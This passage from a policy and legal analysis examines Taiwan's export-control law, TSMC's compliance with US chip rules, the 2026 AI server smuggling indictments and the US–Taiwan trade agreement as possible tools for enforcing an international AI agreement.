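| 22.5 billion, unapproved designer in Singapore with a Chinese parent | No | Yes |
| Two such dies in one package (45 billion), same designer | Yes | Yes |

### TSMC's response

TSMC reacted within about a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story of 20 November, says the company ordered affected work at 16nm and below to stop unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers will generally have to use the older 28nm and 40nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. The story relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations where they applied, and that it would not comment on market rumours.

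According to the same two people, TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which firms package the chips and what routes the chips take. The checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. An intermediary like Sophgo would now face questions about its owners and packaging firm as well as its design. But shareholder records are less useful when the buyer has no visible tie to the final user, and Sophgo's known affiliation was with Bitmain, not Huawei.

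Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7nm process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify how they got this access, but the attestation route would explain it. If they did have access, the halt lost TSMC some business, though probably not much. Customers based in China provided only 9% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and part of that came from older processes that the halt does not affect.

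### What an AI agreement could use

The paperwork for these rules already contains much of what an AI agreement would need for screening buyers. TSMC has to find out who designed a chip and who owns the designer. It also knows the process and the approximate transistor count, and has a record of every order. Drafters could adopt the same questionnaire and formula for counting transistors, and avoid a long argument over how to define an AI chip. They would need to revise the limits regularly, as BIS has planned to do for chips without HBM.

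The current reports can't give a full count of chips because they cover authorised designers but not approved ones. BIS set them up this way because it wanted to know more about companies it had not vetted. Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet are all on the approved list, so the reports leave out the designers of a large share of the world's AI processors. TSMC has the missing figures because it bills these customers too. Extending the reports to every designer would be technically easy, though the customers might object to sharing commercially sensitive figures.

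Confirming that the records are true is harder. TSMC makes the chips, earns money from selling them and writes the reports. The threat of a large fine gives it a reason to be careful, and BIS can compare the reports with licence applications and trade data. But the 2025 rule doesn't require inspectors in fabs to compare the number of wafers with the number of chips reported. In the Sophgo case, TSMC had the order in its own books, but the problem came to light only through an outside company's teardown.

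Teardowns could help verify an AI agreement. The agreement's staff could buy processors on the open market, have a laboratory identify the foundry that made them, and compare the result with the foundry's sales records. They would not need Taiwan's permission or access to a fab. This would work only after the chips had left Taiwan, and only for products the staff could obtain. It would reveal a forbidden sale but not how many chips were involved, as the competing estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained show.

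Access would be a problem even if the records were perfect. Foundries report to BIS, and the 2025 rule gives no other government the right to see the reports, not even Taiwan's, although most of the chips are made there. If China joined an AI agreement, it would be very unlikely to accept a count that only American officials could examine, and those officials would be reluctant to show Beijing the order books of Nvidia and Apple. The Parties could ask TSMC to send its records to a neutral body. TSMC would then need either its customers' consent or a legal obligation that overrides their contracts, and Taiwan's legislature is the most obvious body to create one.

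## Taiwan's 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC

Taiwanese law already lets officials demand exporters' records and refuse permission for certain sales abroad. On 10 June 2025 the International Trade Administration, part of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, used this law to add 601 names to its Strategic High-Tech Commodities (SHTC) Entity List. Exports of controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list need a permit. The new names included Huawei and the foundry SMIC, along with organisations in Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar and elsewhere in China. The additions brought the list to 10,844 organisations and people, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

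The ministry cited national security and the prevention of weapons proliferation. It called the update routine and said that the additions mainly followed the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. But the update was more significant than that, because earlier in 2025 CSIS had found no US ally that publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies in the way the United States does.

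### What changed for exporters

The listing made little difference to TSMC's sales of advanced chips, because TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 and SMIC had been on the US Entity List since that year. The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* argues that the listing affected Taiwan's other exporters more. Before June 2025, they could sell Huawei anything not on Taiwan's list of controlled goods. Since then, almost any sale to Huawei or SMIC may need a permit, including sales of circuit boards, special chemicals, optical lenses and even USB drives. US rules don't cover many of these products.

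The listing also created a barrier that the US government can't remove. If BIS licensed TSMC to supply Huawei, or dropped the foreign direct product rule in a trade deal, TSMC would still need a permit from Taiwan's government. An AI agreement would be more stable with both governments controlling the same sales, particularly since the US has changed its rules so often.

By listing the companies, Taipei also took on some responsibility for enforcement. The Diplomat points out that a leak of TSMC chips to Huawei used to be a matter between TSMC and US regulators. Now other governments can also blame Taiwanese officials for failing to enforce Taiwan's own list.

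### How the Foreign Trade Act works

The legal basis for the listing is Article 13 of the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), which the Ministry of Economic Affairs administers. Its purpose clause lists four aims: "to ensure national security, to implement international cooperation and agreements", to manage trade in strategic goods better, and to make foreign technology easier to access. The clause does not require Taiwan to be a party to the agreements.

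Article 13 forbids the export of SHTC without permission and requires exporters to declare the end user and intended use truthfully. It leaves the ministry to decide which goods are SHTC and which destinations are "restricted regions". The ministry's notice *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022) sets out two main ways in which an export can fall under control:

- The product is on a control list. The main lists cover military goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Separate lists apply to North Korea, Iran and Russia.
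- The product is on no list, but its end use or end user might be connected with nuclear, biological, chemical or missile programmes. This is the "catch-all" control.

Under the notice, any one of several warning signs is enough to trigger the catch-all. One is that the buyer is on the SHTC Entity List. Others are that the buyer won't explain what the product is for, has almost no business history, or orders something that doesn't fit its business. Because Huawei is on the list, the ministry treats anything sold to it as if it might serve a weapons programme, so even a USB drive may need a permit.

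To get a permit, the exporter submits transaction documents and an end-use assurance from the buyer, end user or importing government. Under the *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), a permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Companies with an approved compliance programme can get three-year permits for multiple buyers and countries. Exporters must keep records for five years and show officials where the goods ended up if asked.

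The ministry reviews its control lists every year. In November 2025 it published a draft revision for 60 days of comment, and the 18 items it added took effect in February 2026. An official told the Taipei Times (2025) that the aim was to prevent risks through international cooperation, without a blanket export ban. The ministry based the revision on the lists of international export-control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and dual-use goods. Taiwan follows these groups' lists although it does not belong to them.

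The ministry could probably add AI chips to a list in the same way, without a new law. A company has challenged the Act for leaving so much to officials, but the Taiwan High Court rejected the challenge in a criminal judgment of January 2025 (*臺灣高等法院刑事判決*). It reasoned that exporters could foresee what kinds of goods the government would control, and that the government would adjust which goods it controlled to fit international cooperation and agreements.

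### Why sending AI chips to China was not a crime

*Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (June 2026), a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times, reported that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. According to legal summaries such as Global Sanctions', breaking Taiwan's export controls can lead to five years in prison. These claims can both be true because the prison term depends on the destination.

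The criminal penalties in Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act apply mainly to unauthorised exports of SHTC to restricted regions. For other destinations, Article 27-2 provides only administrative penalties. The 2022 notice names mainland China as a restricted region, along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, but for China the restriction covers only twelve types of chipmaking equipment. All other SHTC exports to China fall under the rules for unrestricted regions. IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities* also names Russia and Belarus, so the ministry has changed the notice since 2022. But Bloomberg's report implies that AI chips bound for China were still outside the criminal provision in mid-2026.

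| Export from Taiwan without a required permit | Restricted region for these goods? | Maximum penalty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled goods to Iran | Yes | Five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million |
| Etching machine to China | Yes | Five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million |
| Controlled AI chip to China | No | Fine of NT$3 million, or loss of export registration |
| Circuit board to Huawei in China | No | Fine of NT$3 million, or loss of export registration |

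The maximum fine is about US$100,000, which is trivial for TSMC. Losing its export registration would severely damage the company, because most of its customers are abroad. The ministry can also suspend an exporter for up to a year, though the exporter may still fill earlier orders that officials verify. These penalties should deter TSMC, but not a trading company set up for one profitable shipment.

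### The 2026 server case

Prosecutors had to work around this gap in their first major case against AI chip smuggling. In May 2026 they asked a court to detain three people for forging documents, according to Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026). On 24 August prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 processors. The defendants included a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at the Taiwan branch of Super Micro, the American company that sold the servers.

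Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the alleged scheme. A Taiwanese reseller called Flying Tiger got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers and ordered 130 servers. It said it would install them in a rented data centre in Taiwan, but the defendants knew the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. Nvidia and Super Micro require a site inspection for orders of more than eight servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly told his company that the inspection was complete.

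Flying Tiger resold 74 of the servers to Chinese buyers. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly to China, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped a shipment of the remaining 56, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan, after noticing irregularities.

Eight of the nine defendants face charges of forgery and breach of trust, the offence of betraying someone whose affairs one manages. The ninth is charged in a related case about money taken from a distributor. Prosecutors want five years in prison, the maximum, for four of the defendants. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), these sentences would be for forgery and breach of trust.

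Such charges can carry prison terms as long as those in the Foreign Trade Act. But they require deception or a breach of trust, and prosecutors could bring them here because Nvidia and Super Micro had rules against what the defendants allegedly did. A seller who knowingly sent AI servers to China with honest paperwork would face only the administrative fine, and only if the export needed a Taiwanese permit. Prosecutors say Flying Tiger's head, who is still at large, made more than US$21.2 million from the resales in this case. The maximum fine is about half a per cent of that.

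More cases may follow, because the economy ministry said in December 2026 that several other diversions of AI servers through third countries were under judicial investigation (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

### Companies missing from Taiwan's list

Wang Tsai-yi, a fellow at the Taiwanese research institute DSET, compared the SHTC Entity List with the US Entity List in an August 2026 report. By the end of 2025, 1,490 organisations were on both lists, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Taiwan had added 55% of the organisations that the United States listed between 2018 and 2025. For US listings from 2023 to 2025, the share was almost 80%. The same calculation for Japan's list gives about 7%.

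Most of the companies missing from Taiwan's list were therefore listed by the United States before 2022, when Taiwan began to follow US listings closely. Wang's main example is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that the United States listed in 2018 but Taiwan still hasn't. According to reports she cites, it could act as an "underground fab" for Huawei. A Taiwanese supplier can sell to Fujian Jinhua without breaking Taiwan's end-user rules, although the sale might break a control on the particular product.

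Wang recommends that officials compare the older US listings and add those most important to Taiwan's own economic security, rather than copy every one. Like the June 2025 additions, this wouldn't require a change in the law. The ministry has kept adding names, including another 145 in June 2026, according to Global Trade Alert.

An AI agreement with its own list of forbidden buyers could use the same procedure, although front companies could get around that list, as with the US list.

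### Four orders under current law

Suppose TSMC receives four orders for AI processors to be made in Taiwan. US rules would block some of them anyway, but this example covers only Taiwan's law.

TSMC needs a permit to ship any chip to a Huawei subsidiary on the SHTC Entity List, whatever the chip's performance. The Foreign Trade Act does not require the ministry to refuse a permit, and it contains nothing like the American presumption of denial. If TSMC ships without a permit, it faces the administrative penalties.

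When a front company is not itself listed, TSMC needs a permit if the chip is on a control list or the transaction shows one of the warning signs. A new company with no business history should trigger the catch-all, but a chip designer with real products and a plausible use for the order, as Sophgo appeared to be, might not. The signs also concern weapons programmes, so a buyer could openly order chips to train commercial AI models without showing any of them.

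Exporting controlled goods through a third country can still be an offence. In December 2018 GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese computer maker Gigabyte, tried to ship panel computers to Iran, but customs officers stopped them because they were on the control list for Iran. A sales manager then sent the same goods to a logistics company in Hong Kong, knowing that they would travel on to Iran. GIGAIPC argued that nobody had proved that they arrived. The High Court upheld its conviction, holding that the offence requires only that the exporter send the goods towards a restricted region.

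That reasoning would help against a reseller supplying Iran, but it would not make reselling AI chips to China a crime, because China is not a restricted region for those chips. Taiwanese officials also have no direct power over a reseller abroad once the chips have left Taiwan. They would have little to charge TSMC with if it knew nothing of the plan.

Nothing in Taiwan's current rules stops a US cloud company from buying more chips than an AI agreement allows. The company is not on the SHTC Entity List, and running a data centre is not a weapons programme. The 2023 regulations even appear to let exporters with an approved compliance programme ship to the United States without a permit, provided the buyer is not on the list. Taiwan could list the cloud company, but it would have to treat an ordinary American customer as a proliferation risk. A limit on quantity would need a different part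 of the Act.

### Quotas, inspections and factories abroad

Taiwan could use Article 16, under which the trade authority can set export quotas to implement "pacts or agreements". That phrase may not cover a treaty Taiwan hasn't joined, so a side agreement between Taiwan and the Parties would provide a firmer legal basis. Article 6 is broader and allows the ministry to suspend exports to particular countries when "international cooperation" requires it, but the ministry has to submit the measure to the legislature for approval.

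Both articles control exports from Taiwan but not TSMC's production. Many of its AI chips go first to Taiwanese companies that build them into servers, and a sale within Taiwan is not an export. TSMC could stay within an export quota while stockpiling chips or selling more to data centres on the island. The Act gives the ministry no power to halt a fab. The fines for evading a quota are also small, at no more than NT$300,000, although officials can take the quota away.

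The Act is more useful for counting chips and checking records. Under Article 24, officials can demand documents about an exporter's business and carry out inspections, and the exporter can't refuse. TSMC's confidentiality agreements with its customers should not block such a demand. Article 25 requires anyone who sees sensitive trade information through their duties to keep it confidential, except for official use, so giving TSMC's figures to an international body would probably need a clearer legal basis.

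Article 20-1 is a small precedent for foreign inspection. It provides for companies that foreign governments hire to inspect goods in Taiwan before shipment, under the ministry's supervision. Taiwan's law can therefore accept inspectors working for other governments as long as Taiwanese officials supervise them, though admitting international inspectors to a fab would go much further.

TSMC could also respond to a limit in Taiwan by building more capacity abroad, which the government can restrict under laws other than the Foreign Trade Act. Taiwanese companies need approval to invest in mainland China or transfer technology there, and the Statute for Industrial Innovation also requires approval for large investments in other countries. The National Security Act makes it a crime to pass designated core technologies to foreign organisations without authority. In April 2026, a court sentenced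 an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC data.

Taipei could use the investment rules to refuse a new fab that would break an agreed limit. The rules would be of little use against fabs it had already approved that were running under another country's laws, such as those in Arizona.

### Why Taipei might act, and what worries it

If Taiwan adopted the terms of an AI agreement as its own export rules, the Parties would not have to rely solely on American law, whose reach is disputed. Taiwanese customs officers could also stop a forbidden shipment at the port, which BIS cannot do.

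Another reason, according to Wang, is that Taiwan's companies make and assemble much of the hardware, so its officials know where controls fail in practice. She argues that Taiwan should use this knowledge to help shape export controls instead of merely complying with American ones. Because Taiwan cannot sign most treaties, it has an obvious interest in being useful to governments that can.

Taiwanese businesses would bear part of the costs. The Diplomat warns that thousands of companies now have to work out whether an ordinary sale needs a permit, and smaller ones have fewer people to do it. In 2026 the ministry held 18 sessions to remind companies of the rules. Investors are also nervous. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on 7 December 2026, the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed in a filing that it was re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan for compliance with US export rules.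 The filing also disclosed a board investigation and a delayed quarterly report, so export controls were probably not the only cause of the fall.

Beijing's reaction is the other concern. After the 2025 listing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". China could also bring a case against Taiwan at the World Trade Organization, since both are members. The Diplomat calls this unlikely, partly because a formal dispute would raise awkward questions about Taiwan's status.

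Taiwan's leaders have been cautious about using chips for political ends. In 2025 they restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's office there, then reversed the decision two days later. Foreign minister Lin Chia-lung said Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon. An internationally agreed limit might be easier to defend at home than a measure against one country, especially if China had accepted it too. But if China stayed out, Taipei would face much the same threat of retaliation as it does over Huawei and would give up far more income.

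## The 2026 US–Taiwan trade agreement

On 12 February 2026 Taiwan promised the United States that it would align its export controls with American ones. The promise is part of the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), which mostly concerns tariffs, farm goods and cars. Once in force, the ART would oblige Taiwan to control the chips TSMC sells abroad, without any depositary having to accept a Taiwanese ratification. But by late November 2026 it had not taken effect. The US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs at the centre of the deal, and Taiwan's government was waiting for Washington to replace them.

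### How AIT and TECRO make agreements

The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taipei at the start of 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act, which became law that April, requires the US government to deal with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a private non-profit corporation. AIT's counterpart in Washington is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). The two offices do most of what embassies do and sign agreements in place of their governments.

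The ART names the two offices as its Parties. Where an ordinary treaty would name a country, it usually uses a phrase such as "the territory represented by TECRO". It defines that territory as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, the name under which Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization.

So that the agreement binds more than the two offices, Article 1.1 gives each a "designated representative" inside its government. AIT's is the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), and TECRO's is the Office of Trade Negotiations in Taiwan's cabinet. References to these representatives also cover any other authority responsible for the matter. For example, when the ART says that TECRO "shall" align export controls, Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs must do the work. Both governments took part openly in the signing. The US trade representative, Jamieson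 Greer, and Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, attended, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

The offices can't bypass their legislatures either. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, AIT's agreements go through the same congressional notification, review and approval as a US agency's agreements. Taiwan's Conclusion of Treaties Act of 2015 also covers agreements made by government-authorised bodies. A written agreement counts as a treaty, and needs the legislature's consent, if it directly affects important economic interests or requires changes to Taiwanese law, and the ART does both.

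The precedent is a trade agreement that AIT and TECRO signed on 1 June 2023. It covered customs procedures, regulation and corruption but cut no tariffs. Taiwan's legislature approved it in July 2023, and Congress passed an Act approving it, which President Biden signed in August. Both legislatures can therefore approve an agreement between the two offices, but this one did not take effect until 10 December 2024, 18 months after the signing, even though it was fairly uncontroversial.

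The ART lets each side decide which "internal procedures" it must complete, and takes effect the day after both sides have reported completing them. The text does not require another Act of Congress, and the administration might not seek one, since existing laws already let presidents adjust many tariffs.

### What the security articles require

Section 5 of the ART covers "economic and national security". Almost all of its duties fall on Taiwan, though many depend on rules Taiwan has not yet written.

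| Article | What Taiwan promises | What it leaves to Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1(1) | To match US import restrictions on other countries' goods that Washington considers relevant to security | Whether to agree that a given country is covered; the legal means |
| 5.2(2) | To issue new rules against the diversion of advanced chips and related goods to "covered nations" | The content of the rules |
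| 5.2(3) | To align its export controls with US rules, particularly the FDPR | How closely, and by what legal means |
| 5.2(5) | To start legal reforms for wider catch-all controls and controls on intangible technology | Whether the legislature passes them |
| 5.2(6) | To consult on restricting dealings with companies on the US Entity List | Which companies to restrict |

Article 5.1(1) applies to imports, so it doesn't limit what TSMC sells abroad. If Washington banned Chinese AI processors on security grounds and notified Taiwan, and the two sides agreed that the article should cover China, Taiwan would have to adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect". An AI agreement could use the same kind of provision to keep out chips from countries that had not joined.

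The "covered nations" in Article 5.2(2) are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ART takes this list from a definition in a US law on military purchasing. If Congress added a country to that definition, Washington could argue that Taiwan's duty now covered that country. Diversion usually means that goods reach a buyer or use that the authorities did not approve. On that reading, Taiwan could still license a sale to China.

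Article 5.2(3) is less clear, because Taiwan could "align" with the FDPR in two ways. It could require its own permit for sales the American rule already restricts, as it has for sales to Huawei since 2025. Or it could write its own FDPR, covering goods made abroad with Taiwanese technology. A chip from TSMC's fab in Kumamoto might then need a Taiwanese permit to leave Japan.

The broader version would be more useful to an AI agreement because it would also cover TSMC's factories abroad. But Taiwan would make the same disputed claim to jurisdiction that the United States makes, with far less power to enforce it.

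In Article 5.2(5), Taiwan promises to "initiate" reforms that would extend its catch-all control beyond weapons programmes to other national security risks. The reforms would also include controls on intangible technology, such as designs and know-how sent by email. Because Taiwan promises only to initiate the reforms, the cabinet could arguably keep that promise by sending the legislature a bill that then fails.

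Either side can end the ART on six months' written notice, without giving a reason. Articles 4.3 and 5.4(6) give only the United States a further right, through AIT, to terminate the ART and reimpose the "reciprocal" tariff if Taiwan signs a digital trade agreement or a new bilateral free trade agreement with a covered nation. These articles don't mention a notice period, so Washington might argue that it could leave at once. Otherwise they add little to the general right to leave beyond a warning to Taipei about deals with Beijing.

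### Why the ART is not in force

President Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs in 2025. Under the ART, Taiwan obtained a 15% rate that would not be added to ordinary duties. The US Supreme Court then ruled Trump's broad tariff policy unlawful, according to a Xinhua report on a similar European deal. Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS dates the ruling to February 2026, the month the ART was signed.

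The ruling removed the legal basis for the tariff that Taiwan had made concessions to reduce, but it did not cancel the ART or affect its articles on export controls. The administration first replaced that tariff with a temporary 10% tariff on all countries. It also opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to practices that Washington considers unfair.

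An investigation into goods made with forced labour ended in July with a 10% tariff on Taiwan. Another, into excess industrial capacity, led on 25 November to a proposed 15% rate, which would not be added to the forced-labour tariff or to ordinary duties. 謝 (2026), in *台灣建議稅率為15%不疊加 鄭麗君：與美國FTA締約國立足點相同*, reports that Taiwan would pay the same rate as Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The proposed rates for China and Vietnam are 20% and 35%, both on top of ordinary duties. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, hearings begin on 25 January, and Cheng expects a final decision in January or February.

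The ART stays with the cabinet until then. Cheng said on 26 November that the government would send it to the legislature, along with a memorandum on investment, once the American procedure was complete and Taiwan had secured its 15% rate (謝's other article that day). More than nine months after the signing, the legislature had therefore still not voted on the agreement. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said the tariff cuts Taiwan had promised on American cars would need further changes to the law even after the ART took effect.

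President Lai's party has no majority in the legislature, so the ART needs opposition votes. On 25 November, with the US report imminent, the two main opposition parties urged the government to handle it carefully and not let elections hold back the economy. Lai's party was optimistic because the ART had already fixed the rate at 15% (應, 2026, *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告 政院：有新進度將說明*).

Taiwan could face higher US tariffs if its legislature rejects the agreement. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, points out that Section 301 sets no maximum tariff. He expects Washington to use it against countries whose legislatures reject their trade deals, possibly by adding together the rates from several investigations (廖, 2026, *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警：301稅率無上限*). Greer has said that the United States will respect the ceilings it agreed to. But the ART doesn't guarantee this, because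 Article 7.4 preserves each side's right to impose additional tariffs for economic or national security and "other similar reasons".

### Putting the ART into practice early

Both sides have begun to act on the ART anyway. In late May the United States announced lower tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and some metal products, backdated to 1 May, in line with concessions Taiwan had won in the agreement. In July Taiwan set up a system for blocking imports linked to forced labour, partly to meet its trade commitments to the United States (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches mechanism to block imports tied to forced labor*, 2026). Taiwan's promise on forced labour was not yet binding, but Cheng said that Washington had taken it into account when it set the 10% tariff (三立新聞網's *美國新關稅出爐！台灣獲10%且不疊加 行政院：持續爭取最佳利益*).

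Plans for wider chip controls have moved more slowly. In June Taiwanese officials were considering limits on sales to every customer in China, not only to listed companies such as Huawei. The limits would probably apply to AI chips above a certain processing power, and smuggling them would become a crime. But the two governments were still negotiating, and Taipei had not decided how closely to follow American policy, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports* (2026). The economy ministry responded on 9 June and published an updated SHTC Entity List at the same time, TechNews reported.

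By October, Taiwan planned to add AI servers and the latest chips to its control list, with up to five years in prison for smugglers. Kung said some of Taiwan's measures would correspond to American ones "because we have made quite some commitments" in the ART trade deal (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

That penalty would apply to sales to China only if the ministry added the goods to the control list and also made China a restricted region for AI chips and servers. It can do the second by issuing a notice.

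In early November the ministry was planning to align Taiwan's rules with the FDPR, to stop the island becoming a route for smuggling AI hardware to China (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). On 6 December, two days after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining shipments in Taiwan, the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips". It gave no details and did not answer questions from the news agency AFP (AFP, in Hürriyet Daily News, *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*). Stan adds that the ministry was discussing the plans with companies.

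That wording is vaguer than Kung's in October, and it came six months after the first reports. The ministry cited the ART and the Foreign Trade Act as the basis for its work. For now, only the Act can give new controls legal force, so the ART is mainly Taipei's reason for considering them.

### Relaying an AI agreement through Washington

The ART could serve as a model for covering TSMC without Taiwan joining an AI agreement. The United States would join, and AIT and TECRO would sign a side agreement in which Taiwan promised the United States that it would carry out the same duties. Taiwan would write those duties into its own law and enforce them at TSMC. It would report to the United States, which would pass the reports on to the other Parties.

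Part of the ART already works like this. Article 3.6 requires Taiwan to adopt the laws needed to comply with the "substantive terms" of 13 intellectual property treaties that it doesn't belong to, including the Berne Convention on copyright and the Patent Cooperation Treaty. Taiwan can copy their rules on what the law must protect, but it can't use the joint filing systems that some of them created, or vote on amendments. Similarly, under a relayed AI agreement, Taiwan could apply a limit on chips but couldn't vote when the Parties revised it.

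The side agreement would have to go well beyond the ART, which covers the four duties unevenly. Its export-control articles deal with screening buyers, but Article 5.4(5) offers only a modest starting point for counting chips and admitting inspectors. It reaffirms the 2023 agreement's rules on exchanging confidential customs information and on compliance visits. Those rules concern customs offences such as evading customs duties, so inspectors would need a new mandate to check production at TSMC.

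The ART doesn't limit production, and it encourages Taiwanese companies to build more chip and AI factories in the United States. AIT and TECRO could add a limit by written amendment or sign a separate agreement. An amendment would take effect 60 days after both sides had reported their approval. Taiwan would still need a law that lets officials halt a fab.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the idea. Suppose an AI agreement allows TSMC to make one million AI processors a quarter, but TSMC makes 1.2 million and the extra 200,000 go to an American cloud company. Japan, which is also a Party, finds out from data centre records. Japan can't bring a complaint against Taiwan, because Taiwan made its promise only to the United States. Japan can complain to Washington, which can then raise the breach with Taipei.

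But under the ART's enforcement clause, a Party that suspects a breach "may" review the terms and take action under its own law. It doesn't have to, and no tribunal or outside government can force it to. In this case Washington would have a reason to do nothing, since an American company has the chips. This conflict of interest would be common, because companies based in North America provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue.

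The drafters could reduce the problem by making the United States answerable for Taiwan's breaches as if they were its own. Japan would then have a claim against a government that had joined. The side agreement could also give other Parties a right to complain directly to Taiwan, which the ART does not. Alternatively, Japan and other governments could sign parallel agreements through their own unofficial offices in Taipei, as Japan did for an investment arrangement with Taiwan in 2011. Several agreements would be harder to negotiate, but TSMC's coverage would no longer depend on a single government.

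A single relay would also fail if the United States withdrew from the AI agreement. The promise between AIT and TECRO could legally survive because it would be a separate agreement, but Washington would have little reason to enforce it and the remaining Parties would have no right to. They would lose the United States and most of the world's leading-edge chip production at the same time. If the side agreement had the ART's termination clause, either office could also end it with six months' notice while the United States stayed in the AI agreement. The drafters could require longer notice or make the duties continue for the other Parties' benefit after an American withdrawal.

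The ART treats China as a country that should not get advanced chips, but an AI agreement that included China would probably let it buy some in return for accepting limits and inspections. Taiwan might then have to allow a sale under the AI agreement while preventing diversion under the ART.

The FDPR clause could adapt, because Taiwan would align with whatever rule Washington had at the time. The diversion clause might not be an obstacle if both governments licensed the sale. Article 5.2(9) is more of a problem, because it bars Taiwan from any arrangement on science and technology cooperation with the authorities of "countries of concern", especially in AI. The ART's definitions don't cover that term, but it almost certainly includes China. A technical group in which Taiwanese and Chinese officials compared methods for counting chips could breach the article. An AI agreement that included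 China would therefore need a side agreement with its own terms, and preferably an explicit exception to the ART.

Beijing would also have to rely on an agreement between Washington and a government it doesn't recognise, and it opposes such agreements. It might accept TSMC's production records from a neutral body, but would be much less likely to accept them from the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT).

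### A shared framework or dependence on Washington?

The ART can be read as a shared legal framework. Taiwan's legislature has to approve it, Taiwanese officials will write the rules, and Taiwanese courts will apply them. Several articles leave Taipei some discretion. For example, it has to consult on the US Entity List but does not have to copy it. The agreement also gives officials a reason to fix problems Taiwan already has, such as the lack of a criminal penalty for smuggling AI chips to China. The ART is an improvement on the FDPR, which BIS applied to TSMC without asking Taipei.

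The ART can also be read as turning American decisions into Taiwanese obligations, and its wording supports this reading. Taiwan "shall" align its controls, while AIT "intends" to notify Taiwan of new import restrictions and "may" take Taiwan's cooperation into account when administering US export controls. If BIS rewrote the FDPR, Taiwan would have to align with the new version.

Events since the signing also support this view. After the court ruling, Premier Cho Jung-tai could only say he hoped Washington would follow the ART when it moved the tariffs to other laws (中央社's *美301調查 卓榮泰：努力確保依ART對台做有利判斷* (2026)). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted an expert who called Taiwan's ruling party a "pawn" of the United States (*Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026)). That is propaganda and ignores Taiwan's own interest in stopping smuggling, but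 the text of the agreement is unbalanced.

The dependence reading currently seems closer to the truth, mainly because Taiwan's government has timed its submission of the agreement to the legislature around the American tariff schedule. This dependence could help an AI agreement as long as Washington wanted strict limits, since Taipei would find it hard to refuse them. If Washington lost interest, the limits would last only if Taiwan had put them in its own statutes and was willing to keep enforcing them.

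## Taiwan's promises to follow treaties it cannot join

Under a side agreement with Washington, Taiwan would promise nothing to the other Parties to an AI agreement. Taiwan could instead make a promise to all of them by publicly announcing that it will follow the agreement's terms without joining. Lawyers call this a unilateral declaration. Taiwan has made such promises about treaties ranging from human rights treaties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments' responses have varied widely by treaty.

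### When a public promise binds a government

In 1974 France was still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and Australia and New Zealand had sued it at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. That summer French officials began saying that the tests would soon move underground. In a diplomatic note of 10 June, France told New Zealand that the coming tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". New Zealand's prime minister replied that this was not an unqualified renunciation. The French president left out the qualification at a press conference in July. In October his defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed when someone pointed out that he had not repeated the earlier phrase.

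That December the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France. Nobody had to accept the promise or give anything in return. Neither government had acknowledged a binding promise. France had stayed away from the proceedings and denied that any rule of law required it to stop testing, and New Zealand thought the statements still left room for more tests. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), decided the same day, rests on the same principle.

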